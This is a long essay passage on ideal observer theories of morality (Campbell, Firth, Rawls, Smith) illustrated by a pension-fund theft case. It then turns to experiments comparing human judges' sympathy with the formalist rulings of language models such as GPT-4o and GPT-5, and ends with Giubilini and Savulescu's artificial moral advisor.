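- It is *rational*, meaning that it draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, and wants each means to its ends in proportion to how well that means would work.
- It is *benevolent*, meaning that it cares impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures.
- It is *minimal*, meaning that it has the simplest psychology that could produce the other three traits.

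On this theory, something is morally valuable if and only if it prompts a certain kind of attitude in this observer, and it is valuable because it does so. Desires, wishes and fears all qualify. Beliefs don't, because their only standard of correctness is truth. Excluding beliefs keeps the theory from being circular, as it would be if disapproving of an act meant believing it to be wrong.

Campbell would also drop "right", "duty" and "obligation" from moral language and speak only of better and worse. The clerk's options can be ranked by how strongly the observer desires them, but Campbell finds nothing in those desires that corresponds to a duty. Saying that this observer approves of the theft therefore means only that it prefers the theft to some alternative.

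Firth had argued that nobody could say which facts were relevant without consulting an omniscient observer. Campbell answers by defining relevance through a procedure in which the observer is given all the facts and then loses them one at a time, repeated for every possible order. A fact is relevant if, in at least one order, removing it changes the observer's reaction. Every order is needed because one fact can hide the importance of another. In Campbell's example, a man gives his wife lilies, which make her smile and laugh. Either effect would be enough for the observer to favour the gift, so removing the smile makes no difference while the laugh remains. If the laugh is removed first, removing the smile does change the reaction. Nobody could carry out this procedure, but it seems to show that "relevant" has a meaning that doesn't presuppose an omniscient judge.

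### Benevolence in place of human nature

Firth did not require his observer to be compassionate, relying instead on normal human nature to keep the observer from enjoying everyone's pain. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason why such an observer should prefer people to be happy. Campbell develops the objection by arguing that if an accident killed everyone except sadists and psychopaths, they would be the normal human beings, and on Firth's view what is valuable would change as a result.

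A defender of Firth could define "normal" by the people actually alive now. Campbell accepts that this would work, but thinks it makes value depend on an accident. David Lewis, who held a theory of this type, had the same worry. On his theory, if human beings had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, it would have been true for them to say that these were values.

Campbell also asks why we want to exclude sadists. The reason must be that healthy adults have something sadists lack, so we may as well name it and require it directly. Campbell proposes that it is care for welfare.

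This is a good argument for defining the observer as caring, but a weaker one for giving the observer no other concerns. Most healthy adults also mind being lied to, and mind unfairness even when it doesn't harm them, and many sadists lack these concerns too.

### Care, desire and the civil servant

Whether an unfeeling being could be benevolent depends on what benevolence is. Campbell considers two accounts. On the thinner one, it is a desire for welfare for its own sake. On the richer one, which draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, it is a form of care. If I merely want you to do well and you don't, I may be disappointed. If I care about you, I am also liable to be anxious before you have an operation, relieved when you recover and sad on your behalf if you don't. Care in this sense is more than a passing feeling, since I still care about you while I am asleep. But it does require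 the capacity to feel, so a being that could never feel anything could not have it.

Campbell leans towards care. The minimal observer may seem to call for the simpler attitude, but Campbell replies that simplicity is only one aim. Campbell adds that most of us would want to know how a better version of ourselves would feel about a person's suffering, as well as what it would want done.

Christian Coons, another philosopher who thinks that welfare is what matters in ethics, illustrates the difference with a civil servant in a department of human welfare. The civil servant becomes so devoted to the work that they value welfare for its own sake, but they care for no one and don't think anyone deserves care. Coons thinks this person has missed that welfare matters because people matter. Campbell imagines the civil servant making decisions mechanically and coldly from a spreadsheet, and agrees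 that something is missing. An observer who cared would also be capable of regret, love, shame and admiration, and Campbell doubts that the civil servant could feel any of these.

Even so, the two would choose the same acts, since both want as much welfare as possible. Feeling only adds to the observer's reactions. The caring observer might be sorry for the pensioners while preferring that the clerk rob them, and the civil servant would have the same preference without being sorry.

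Campbell's observer also needs less imagination than Firth's. Campbell has a friend who finds beetroot disgusting and has perhaps never imagined enjoying it, but who buys Campbell beetroot crisps out of kindness. To do this, the friend needs to know that Campbell likes them and to care about Campbell. Some imagination may be necessary for learning to care about anyone, but a judge who already cares and has the facts about welfare doesn't need to vividly imagine each person's experience.

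### Is benevolence already a moral trait?

Most people regard benevolence as a virtue. If we choose a benevolent observer because benevolence is good, and then say that things are good because this observer favours them, our reasoning seems circular. Jonathan Harrison compared this way of choosing an observer's traits to rigging an election, since we keep redefining the observer until it approves of what we already approved of.

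Campbell answers by defining "benevolent" as having an impartial care for welfare, and we can find out whether someone has that without deciding whether it is admirable. The description of the observer contains no moral words, so the theory doesn't explain moral value in terms of itself. This reply holds only if welfare isn't a moral notion either, but that seems plausible, since a doctor can tell that a patient is doing badly without taking a view on ethics.

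Campbell concedes that the *reasons* for choosing benevolence are somewhat circular, because they draw on moral beliefs we already hold. The defence is that the theory is a proposal to revise our concept of moral value, not a description of it, and any such proposal has to start from some idea of what morality is about. An observer who cared only about destroying red barns in Ohio would be a bad choice because morality isn't about barns. Campbell adds that David Enoch, who raised the objection to theories of this kind, accepts that it doesn't apply to revisionary ones.

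That answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves the theory with less authority over people who would have revised the concept differently. Campbell offers them a test involving two switches. The first would make a world of miserable people happier without changing how free they are, and Campbell thinks there is moral pressure to flip it. The second would make everyone freer without making anyone happier, and Campbell finds no moral pressure to flip that one. Someone who would flip both thinks freedom matters in its own right, and Campbell admits to having no argument that would change their mind. They could build an observer who also cared about freedom, and we couldn't tell from either observer's reactions which one to consult.

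### The pension fund in units of welfare

Suppose that we can measure welfare in units, that the operation is worth 400 units to the daughter, and that each pensioner who loses £40 loses 1 unit. If *n* pensioners share the cost, the theft changes total welfare by

400 − *n*.

With 300 pensioners the total rises by 100 units, so Campbell's observer prefers the theft to doing nothing. If the operation costs £20,000 and 500 pensioners lose £40 each, the total falls by 100, and the observer prefers that the clerk do nothing. Hare's archangel would reach the same verdicts if the strength of people's preferences matched these figures, but it might not. A pensioner who never noticed the loss may still have a strong preference against theft, which the archangel would count. Campbell's observer would count it only if the theft made that pensioner's life worse.

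With exactly 400 pensioners, total welfare is the same whether or not the clerk steals, so the observer is indifferent. This is a version of Campbell's own test. Many people would still think it better if the clerk didn't steal. Campbell could reply that we have learned to dislike theft because it usually does harm, and that we carry this dislike over to cases where the gains and losses cancel out. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to believe that the pensioners have no other reason to object.

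The observer can take account of the broken trust only through its effects. If each of the 300 pensioners also lost half a unit from worrying about their savings, the total loss would be 450 units and the theft would no longer be an improvement. By the same reasoning, the theft would still be an improvement if the clerk hid it well enough to prevent the worry.

The ranking also depends on which options we include. If the surgeon would have waived the fee, asking would have gained 400 units without making anyone worse off. The theft then comes second, 300 units behind asking and 100 ahead of doing nothing. Campbell would give only this ranking and would not add that the clerk acted wrongly.

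An observer who prefers this theft may still want clerks to be people who never steal, since a fund run by such people is likely to do better over the years. Campbell accepts that the observer's desires about single acts, kinds of act and traits of character can conflict, and holds that no further fact determines which should take priority.

### Many people treated as one

A pensioner in either fund has the same complaint, having lost 1 unit to a clerk who didn't ask. The verdict changes only because the larger fund has more pensioners. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), Rawls argues that a perfectly sympathetic spectator goes wrong by combining people's gains and losses in this way.

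Rawls begins with a single person, who can often sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later because the same person has both. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society. Rawls quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who asked why, if it is rational for me to choose the pain of the dentist to avoid a toothache, it isn't rational to choose a similar pain for Jones to spare Robinson a toothache. One answer is that Jones gets nothing for it. A person who lost 1 unit on each of 300 days and then gained 400 would come out ahead, but the 300 pensioners never do.

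Rawls thinks the sympathetic spectator makes the step from one person to many look natural. The spectator imagines being each person in turn and feels some of their pleasure or pain. Imagined pains cancel out imagined pleasures, and the remainder determines how strongly the spectator approves. In our case, one mind feels 400 units of imagined relief against 300 of imagined annoyance. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

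The objection is aimed at ideal observers that are perfectly sympathetic and decide by the total of their sympathies. Firth's observer is not a target because, as Rawls points out, Firth said too little about its interests for any principle to follow from them, so it might well approve of the principles Rawls favours. Campbell's observer is open to the same objection even though it needn't share anyone's feelings. Campbell illustrates the observer's rationality by saying that if it knows that one person will gain 100 units and another will gain 100, it also knows that 200 units will be gained overall. The sum is correct, but it doesn't give the observer a reason to care about the total.

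Rawls also doubts that benevolence gives any guidance when we do keep people separate. A parent who loves two children equally and can pay for only one operation can't decide which child should have it by loving them both more. Rawls says benevolence is "at sea" when the people we care about have conflicting claims. Adding up the children's welfare would settle the matter, but it would treat them as one person.

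Campbell accepts that consequence. Drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, Campbell argues that the boundaries between people matter less than we suppose. If I lived to be a thousand, I might now have less in common with myself at that age than with some 25-year-old stranger alive at the time, and Campbell thinks I would in that case have more self-interested reason to care about the stranger. But this is at most a reason to doubt the unity of one very long life. The daughter and the pensioners are alive now and share almost none of their memories or plans, so the boundary between them seems as sharp as ever. If there are real boundaries within a life as well, we might conclude that we should be more reluctant to impose losses on our own distant future selves, without becoming more willing to impose them on other people.

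### Choosers who do not know who they are

Rawls instead gets impartiality from ignorance. In his "original position", people agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as having no knowledge of their personal characteristics or their social and historical circumstances. For example, they don't know whether they are rich or poor, or what they will want from life.

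Rawls calls these choosers "mutually disinterested", meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. They aren't disinterested in Firth's sense, because each has a great deal at stake. They feel neither affection nor rancour towards one another, and they aren't envious. But since any of them might turn out to hold any position in society, each has to look after every position to look after themselves. Rawls says that this combination of mutual disinterest and ignorance "achieves much the same purpose as benevolence", and does so more simply, because nobody has to decide how strong the benevolence should be.

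Ignorance alone doesn't rule out adding people's welfare together. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a similar choice in which each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone. A self-interested person choosing this way would reach the same verdicts as the benevolent observer in both cases. In the smaller case, with 301 positions, a rule permitting the theft offers an average gain of about a third of a unit, so the chooser would accept it. With 500 pensioners, the rule brings an average loss of about a fifth of a unit, so the chooser would refuse it.

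Rawls avoids this result by denying that his choosers have any basis for estimating their chances. He argues that they would therefore compare societies by the worst position in each. They would insist on equal basic liberties, and would allow inequalities in wealth and authority only if there was fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefited the people with the least.

If the choosers looked only to the worst position in the pension fund case, they would favour moving the money whether 300, 500 or 5,000 pensioners shared the cost, because the worst position is probably that of a child who needs an operation and can't have one. Rawls would object to applying the method this directly, because he meant it for a society's main institutions. The choosers would do better to set up a public scheme that paid for operations out of taxes and gave clerks no access to pensions. That seems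 the right thing to want, but it would come too late to help the trustees.

Rawls's choosers need interests of their own but no sympathy for anybody. Rawls expects the citizens of a just society to have a sense of justice and to respect one another's claims, so the choosers are not a model for how people should live.

### Comparing perspectives without merging them

Rawls traced his sympathetic spectator to Hume and Smith. Ben-Moshe (2021) replies in *Comprehensive or Political Liberalism?* that the objection does not apply to Smith, whose spectator imagines each person's situation from that person's point of view and compares them, without combining everyone's desires into a single set. The best evidence is Smith's condemnation of the poor man who steals from a rich one, because a spectator who added up gains and losses would approve whenever the thief gained more than the owner lost.

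Ben-Moshe's later article on Smith makes the reply clearer by using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between *occupying* a perspective and *recognising* it. A trustee can occupy one pensioner's perspective by imagining being that pensioner, and can also recognise that the other pensioners and the daughter have perspectives that matter just as much. Neither step requires adding up everyone's pains and pleasures. Rawls's spectator also imagines being each person in turn, and merges them only afterwards, by letting their pains and pleasures cancel out.

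Smith's account of resentment helps explain why the number of victims might not decide the matter. He thought that when someone wrongs us, we are most enraged by "the little account which he seems to make of us". The clerk slighted each pensioner by treating their savings as available. If an impartial spectator can share one pensioner's resentment at this, the theft was unjust to that pensioner, whether there were 299 other victims or 499.

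The reply is less helpful when nobody has done anything wrong, because the spectator then has no resentment to share. Suppose the fund has a surplus of £12,000, and its rules let the trustees either pay for the daughter's operation or give each pensioner £40. The spectator can imagine what each choice would mean to the daughter and to each pensioner, and can recognise them all as equals, but the trustees still need to know whether 300 small benefits outweigh one large one. Ben-Moshe grants that sympathy alone can't settle such conflicts, and proposes that people who have taken up the spectator's standpoint should agree on principles, each imagining what it would be like to live as every other member of society. Ben-Moshe expects them to choose principles close to Rawls's and reject utilitarian ones, but does not claim to have derived any particular principle.

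## Human judges and language models decide the same legal cases

Most real judges say they set aside their feelings about the people who appear before them. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, recall that Elena Kagan was asked at her 2010 confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court whether a judge might ever rely on feelings, at least in a very close case. Kagan answered that "it's law all the way down". Lawyers use the term formalism for deciding a case by rule and precedent alone. The legal realists of the early twentieth century doubted that judges live up to it. They thought a judge's mood, or liking for one of the parties, influences many decisions and determines some.

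Judges may not know whether the person a case concerns affects their rulings, so asking them is not much use. Researchers instead give many judges the same legal question and vary the person. If the rulings differ by more than chance would explain, something besides the law has affected them. Law students and language models can decide the same cases, so their rulings can be compared fairly directly with those of judges.

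### The general's appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges read the documents on iPads and wrote short explanations of their decisions.

The defendant was the most senior officer in his country's army. He had sent ammunition, fuel and salaried officers to an allied force in Bosnia, knowing that it was shelling and shooting civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting its crimes. The only legal question on appeal was whether help must be "specifically directed" at a crime to count as aiding and abetting. The defence argued that it must. The prosecution disagreed, but conceded that if the defence was right, the general had to go free.

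One of the two things Spamann and Klöhn varied was the defendant. Half the judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers said he deeply regretted the bloodshed. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a political party. According to the prosecution, he had told the trial court he regretted only that "too few of Serbia's enemies died". None of these differences affects whether either man aided and abetted a crime.

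The experiment also varied the precedent. One earlier decision, *Vasiljević*, seemed to require specific direction, but mentioned it only in passing while defining something else. The other, *Šainović*, rejected the requirement after a long discussion, although its facts were different. Law professors who read a description of the experiment predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

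They were wrong. According to the experiment's *Online Appendix*, 7 of the 17 judges (41%) who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction. The rate for Vuković was about 45 percentage points higher. The precedent had no detectable effect. Among Horvat's judges, 3 of the 6 with the precedent that favoured him upheld the conviction, as did 4 of the 11 with the precedent against him.

The judges' written reasons discuss the precedent, the statute and the consequences of each reading of the law. Spamann and Klöhn report that the reasons do not mention the defendant's characteristics. The only near-exception in the appendix comes from a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and complained that Horvat had failed to discipline his officers at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

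The judges' written reasons also show how easily a competent lawyer can get around an unwelcome precedent. Several judges who upheld a conviction despite *Vasiljević* called the troublesome passage dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and don't bind later judges. One judge who freed Horvat accepted that *Šainović* had rejected specific direction, but found that Horvat's help had not contributed enough to the crimes, a point Horvat's own lawyers had not raised. These are respectable arguments, and we can't tell from reading them whether the judges reached their decisions by applying the law or chose the outcome first because of who the defendant was.

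The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few judges, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 75 points. Some judges also seem to have recorded the wrong decision. Two of the ten who voted to free Horvat gave reasons for upholding his conviction, and at least one judge made the same mistake in Vuković's case. Correcting these votes would probably narrow the gap but leave most of it.

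What the researchers call "sympathy" combines several differences. Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality as well as remorse. The victims in Vuković's case were in Sarajevo and those in Horvat's were in Mostar, and an American judge was more likely to remember the siege of Sarajevo from the news. The judges may have disliked Vuković's remark, or Serbs, or both.

### Law students and more judges

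In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024), 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same appeal, and their results were the reverse of the judges'. The students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no strong connection with the defendant. The students also moved through the documents differently from the judges and gave different kinds of reasons.

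Later studies of judges found smaller effects of sympathy or none. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 9 percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The total includes 29 Americans from the original experiment, so the gap among the other judges was probably closer to 5 points.

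Precedent still had very little effect, although the researchers now used a much stronger one. It was a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on exactly these facts, which had freed the general. Judges who read it upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges who read the opposing precedent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case about a car accident. The parties lived in one state and the accident happened in another, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming courts follow the rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers varied the court, the two states, and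 which party was more sympathetic.

About 77% of the judges followed the law under the rule, and fewer than half did under the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect. But many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages, which Klerman and Spamann had not expected. They describe some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

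A judge who thinks injured people should be fully compensated, and applies this view to every injured person, does not favour any individual party and so has, in Firth's terms, no particular interest. Judges can therefore depart from the law without being partial to anyone. The departures in the accident case seem to reflect a shared moral opinion more than sympathy for one person.

The accident study doesn't rule out an effect of sympathy on judges. With about 30 judges in each group, a real difference of 15 points could easily go undetected. The sympathetic and unsympathetic parties may also have differed less than Horvat and Vuković did, since few people feel as strongly about a bad driver as about a general who wishes more people had died.

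### Larger numbers, shorter cases

The best evidence that sympathy affects judges comes from Wistrich and colleagues, who gave written cases to more than 1,800 judges, most of them American, at training events between 2008 and 2013. Each judge read one version of a case. The study had many more judges than Spamann's but gave them much less material, about a page per case.

The visa case closely resembles our clerk's. A Peruvian man has pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the court must decide whether this counts as forging an identification card. In one version, a drug cartel has hired him to track down someone who stole its money. In the other, he wants to earn enough for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Of the judges who read about the hired man, 60% ruled that he had committed forgery, compared with 44% of those who read about the father.

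| Case | Ruling | Less sympathetic version | More sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa | Was forgery | 60% (cartel's man) | 44% (father) |
| Medical marijuana | Charge dismissed | 54% (man of 19, mild illness) | 84% (man of 55, dying of cancer) |
| Strip search in jail | For the plaintiff | 50% (armed robber) | 84% (student protester) |
| Credit card debt | Debt cancelled | 32% (spring break trip) | 52% (visit to sick mother) |
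| Drugs in a locker | Evidence admitted | 55% (heroin) | 44% (marijuana) |

The difference in the locker case was only marginally significant. It was slightly reversed in an early version of the strip-search case, where Ohio appeal judges ruled for a Catholic nun less often than for an armed robber.

At least one of the variations was legally relevant. The marijuana law in the second case covered "serious or debilitating" conditions, and the younger man's doctor said that his illness was not debilitating. Wistrich and colleagues had asked only whether a doctor's statement could count if the defendant obtained it after his arrest, but a judge might reasonably have considered the rest of the law. The visa case avoids this problem, because nothing in the definition of forgery depends on why someone wants to enter the country.

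Even there, most judges would apparently have ruled the same way for both men. The difference was 16 points, although the researchers had made one a loving father and the other a cartel's hired tracker. Together, the studies suggest that sympathy affects judges' readings of the law, mostly when the law is unclear, and usually by much less than 45 points.

The strip-search case also included a test of correction. Some judges read that the plaintiff was suing alone, and others that the plaintiff represented everyone the jail had searched. Support for the student was 84% in the first version and 65% in the second, while support for the robber was about half in both. The legal question was the same in both versions, because even a student suing alone was challenging the whole policy. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the second version reminded judges of the many other prisoners, most of whom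 were not much like the student. Batson's students were given no such reminder of the other children on Sheri Summers's waiting list.

### The same cases, given to GPT

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the general's appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with the same variations of defendant and precedent. Its rulings depended strongly on the precedent but not on whether the defendant was sympathetic. In both respects it resembled the students rather than the judges.

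In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make the model rule more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, and in another prompt told it explicitly to consider sympathy, but neither approach worked. They report that the model's responses sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts, but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

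Claude, another language model, wrote that article as a summary of Posner and Saran's paper, and they lightly edited it. Its claim that GPT-4o's formalism comes from the model's architecture goes beyond the evidence. In the experiment, a few prompts did not change one model's behaviour, but further training might have changed it without altering the architecture.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the car-accident experiment with a newer model, GPT-5. It followed the law in every case, under both Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard, while the judges followed it in 52% of cases. In an April 2026 lecture on both experiments, Posner said, "The AI was a formalist" (quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

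Other tests had mixed results. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) measured two biases in several models. The halo effect, in which a person's good reputation or status improves our opinion of everything else about them, was weaker in the models than in people. The virtuous victim effect, in which we think better of people because someone has wronged them, was stronger. So a model may ignore a general's remorse and still judge a victim's character too generously. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that defendants' emotional statements could help or harm them with simulated jurors.

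In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model tested gave prison sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper presents as a sign of greater accuracy. But a program that always printed the average would match it exactly. Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual judges but keeps any bias they share, so closeness to the average is good evidence of consistency but not of fairness.

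### Who followed the law?

*Judge AI* says that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. That is doubtful for the general's appeal, because neither precedent settled the case. *Vasiljević* mentioned specific direction only in passing, and the facts of *Šainović* were different. The statute made aiding and abetting a crime without defining it, so a judge who declined to follow *Vasiljević* and upheld the conviction could have been reading the statute correctly. A model that followed whichever precedent was latest may have been giving weak precedents too much weight.

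In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) go further and argue that applying legal terms always involves value judgments, so handing the task to a language model can't make it objective. Their argument seems right for "aiding and abetting". To decide whether the term covers a general who supplies an army that he knows is killing civilians, a court has to weigh the danger of letting such people escape punishment against the danger of making every arms supplier a criminal. The argument is less convincing for Wyoming's rule, since working out where a car crashed takes very little moral judgment. GPT-5's perfect score on that rule is a success, and a party whose damages depended on the answer would have good reason to prefer it to a judge.

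Posner's lecture offers an explanation for the models' formalism. Models learn law largely from what he calls its "official story", the reasons judges give in their published opinions. Those reasons leave out the judge's sympathies and the pressures on the court. A model trained on them would learn that judges cite precedents, but it would have much less chance to learn how often judges rule for a defendant because they like him.

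He also objects that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of the federal judges. They wrote about precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and almost never about the defendant, who apparently did affect them. For both judges and models, we learn more by changing one fact and seeing whether the ruling changes than by asking for an explanation.

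### Irrelevant to the law, relevant to morality

The law excludes many facts that matter morally. Whether Horvat aided and abetted a crime in 1995 doesn't depend on whether he was sorry afterwards, and a court that based its verdict on regret would encourage defendants to fake it. But a moral judge has no statute to determine which facts count, and the theories in the earlier sections differ in how they treat the two generals' attitudes.

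Hume judged acts as signs of character, so he would treat Vuković's remark as evidence of why Vuković sent the ammunition, and therefore of how bad a man he was. Smith's spectator would also want to know the motive. Horvat's later regret can't change what his motive was, but it might soften the spectator's resentment and so affect how much punishment the spectator could approve of. Firth's observer already knows both men's motives, so it wouldn't need the remark as evidence. It could still react to remorse, provided it reacted the same way to anyone's.

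A defendant's nationality, by contrast, has no bearing on whether he did wrong, so a judge who reacted to his being a Serb made a moral mistake as well as a legal one. Because the experiment varied nationality and remorse together, GPT-4o may have avoided a prejudice by not reacting to the defendant, but it may also have overlooked a moral reason.

A formalist judge, like Firth's observer, is consistent and has no favourites. But Firth's observer knows everything and may react to any of it, while a formalist deliberately ignores most facts. To convict our clerk of theft, a formalist needs to know only that the clerk dishonestly took money belonging to the fund, not that the daughter was ill or that the surgeon would have waived the fee. A formalist is also no more impartial than the rules. A judge who applied the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 to the letter would have consistently sent people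 back to slavery.

Formalism also has little in common with Smith's spectator, who imagines how things are for everyone involved, but the federal judges don't seem to have met that standard either. They read about one general's regret or the other's contempt, while the victims appeared in the papers as "hundreds of civilians", without names or stories. If the judges felt more for Horvat than for Vuković, their sympathy was probably the uncorrected kind that Smith thought the spectator had to overcome.

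Someone can decide cases as a formalist with strong feelings or with none, so a lack of feelings may not explain why GPT-4o was a formalist. The students presumably felt as much about the two generals as the judges did, and they still followed the precedent. A language model trained to predict judges' votes might learn to favour remorseful defendants without feeling anything for them. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about a judge's emotions, except that people with ordinary feelings, or at least students, can keep those feelings out of a legal ruling.

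### Are experienced judges wiser or only less careful?

Posner and Saran think the judges' departures from the rules may be part of what makes them good judges. Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would rather have an experienced judge decide their case. If the judges depart from formalism and the students don't, perhaps experience has taught the judges when following a rule would be unjust.

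The argument doesn't rule out that experienced judges may be better than students for other reasons, such as knowing when a witness is lying or how to run a trial, and worse in this respect. Similarly, experienced drivers are safer than learners even though they often check their mirrors less.

Sympathy does not seem to grow with time on the bench either. In the visa case, newly appointed judges were 13 percentage points more likely to rule against the cartel's man than against the father. For experienced judges the gap was 16 points, which is not a meaningful difference. New judges have usually practised law for years, so they may have learned to favour sympathetic parties before their appointment. In the marijuana case, though, Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two men almost identically (74% and 76% dismissed the charge), while the rates among non-specialists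 were 65% for one man and 100% for the other. This suggests that expertise reduces the effect of sympathy, but each group had fewer than 20 judges, and bankruptcy judges, who are also specialists, favoured the debtor with the sick mother by 20 points.

A better defence of departing from the rules appeals to particular cases. William Brennan, who sat on the Supreme Court until 1990, thought that passionate responses were desirable in judging. He credited empathy for one of his best-known opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which protected people on welfare from wrongly losing their benefits. People who write rules can't foresee every case, and a judge who imagines what a ruling will do to someone may notice a problem the rule-makers hadn't considered. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that when two outcomes were almost equally defensible, only an inhumane judge could keep the merits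 out of mind.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Emotional Influences on Judges*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie argue that sympathy "creates different law for different people". They also worry that prejudice can influence a judge's decision as an emotion the judge doesn't recognise as prejudice. When they asked Minnesota judges to set punitive damages against a polluting company, the judges awarded 50% more if the company came from neighbouring Wisconsin. People may feel slightly more sympathy for an injured farmer when the company responsible is an outsider. Because rulings set precedents, one judge's passing sympathy can also affect people in later cases.

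Hume's defence of rules, which he also based on sympathy, offers an answer to Devlin. He argued that a single ruling may do harm, but the whole system protects everyone. If Hume was right, a sympathetic spectator might want courts to employ formalists. In terms of the earlier distinction between a standard and a method, a judge who feels nothing for the parties could be a good way to reach results that a feeling spectator would approve of.

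That argument depends on the rules being good, or at least on someone being able to change them. It is strongest against sympathy that judges keep to themselves. A judge who thinks a remorseful general should go free can write down why, and a higher court can then examine the reason and either reject it or apply it to the next remorseful general. The judges in the 2016 experiment gave nobody this chance. Brennan, by contrast, defended better treatment of people on welfare in a published opinion, which produced a rule that covered all of them.

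Judges may also properly consider much of what formalists exclude, such as a defendant's background and motives, when they choose a sentence. The federal judges in the visa case gave the father about two and a half months less than the cartel's man, whether or not they ruled that he had committed forgery. They were also less likely to find that the father had committed forgery, though they could have ruled identically on that question and shown all their sympathy in the sentence. A court trying the clerk could convict without considering the daughter and then take full account of her when deciding between prison and repayment. A model that ignores sympathetic facts when interpreting a statute would be more useful for deciding guilt than for choosing a sentence.

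## The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would apply its user's principles, much as a formalist judge applies the law's principles whatever anyone feels about the parties. They call it an artificial moral advisor and model it on Firth's ideal observer. It was only a proposal in 2017, though a phone app from the Humane Eating Project already did a small part of the job by finding restaurants that served vegan food or humanely raised meat.

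Giubilini and Savulescu think people need an artificial moral advisor because they often fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of, or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. People who sincerely believe in equality can still judge others by racist intuitions. The advisor would leave people's values alone and work out what those values require in a given case.

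### From principles to advice

The user first supplies moral criteria, such as a concern for animal welfare. Users who have no theory of their own instead answer questions about particular situations, and the software works out rules from their answers. The software then gathers the facts relevant to those criteria, compares the options and recommends the one that fits best. It may also rank the others. For a strict utilitarian, the ranking would depend only on expected benefit. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure of the details could choose a version that Catholic experts had programmed.

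Moral experts would also install "moral filters", which no user could switch off. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software should refuse to advise on killing or stealing, so it would not help our clerk decide whether to take the £12,000. They accept that theft is sometimes justified, for instance to save someone from starving. But they think that such cases are very rare and that a user who gets no advice is no worse off than someone without the software.

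The clerk might still benefit from the software. If the clerk asked how to pay for an operation, it could look up loans, charities and hospital fee policies, and it might suggest talking to the surgeon. If the surgeon was willing to waive the fee, learning that would help the clerk more than a verdict on theft.

### How much of Firth's observer is left

Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, because Firth saw no way to pick out the relevant ones without assuming a view about morality. The advisor has to select facts, and it uses the user's principles to do so. This makes the software practical but limits what the user can find out. A diner who asks only about animal welfare won't learn that the restaurant cheats its waiters, even if that would have changed the diner's mind.

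The advisor is only partly omnipercipient. It can use many facts at once, but Giubilini and Savulescu describe its work as gathering, modelling, interpreting and processing information, which it could do without imagining what losing £40 is like for a particular pensioner.

Its advice is also conditional, in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." Suppose the clerk's advisor recommends one thing and a pensioner's recommends the opposite. The recommendations don't contradict each other, because they start from different principles. Giubilini and Savulescu think conditional advice respects the user's autonomy, but it means giving up Firth's explanation of how the clerk and the pensioner can really disagree.

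The software would favour nobody "unless specifically instructed to do so". A user could tell it to put one child first, or the user. Firth's observer takes no such instructions, so the two are disinterested in different senses. The advisor is more like a solicitor, who has no stake in the dispute but works for one side.

Giubilini and Savulescu say the advisor would be dispassionate, meaning unaffected by emotions, even love and compassion, "exactly like Firth's ideal observer". But Firth ruled out only emotions aimed at particular people as such, so his observer, unlike the advisor, can be sorry for any sick child. The advisor could still recommend sympathy or anger where the situation called for them, and Giubilini and Savulescu think it could do this reliably only from a dispassionate standpoint.

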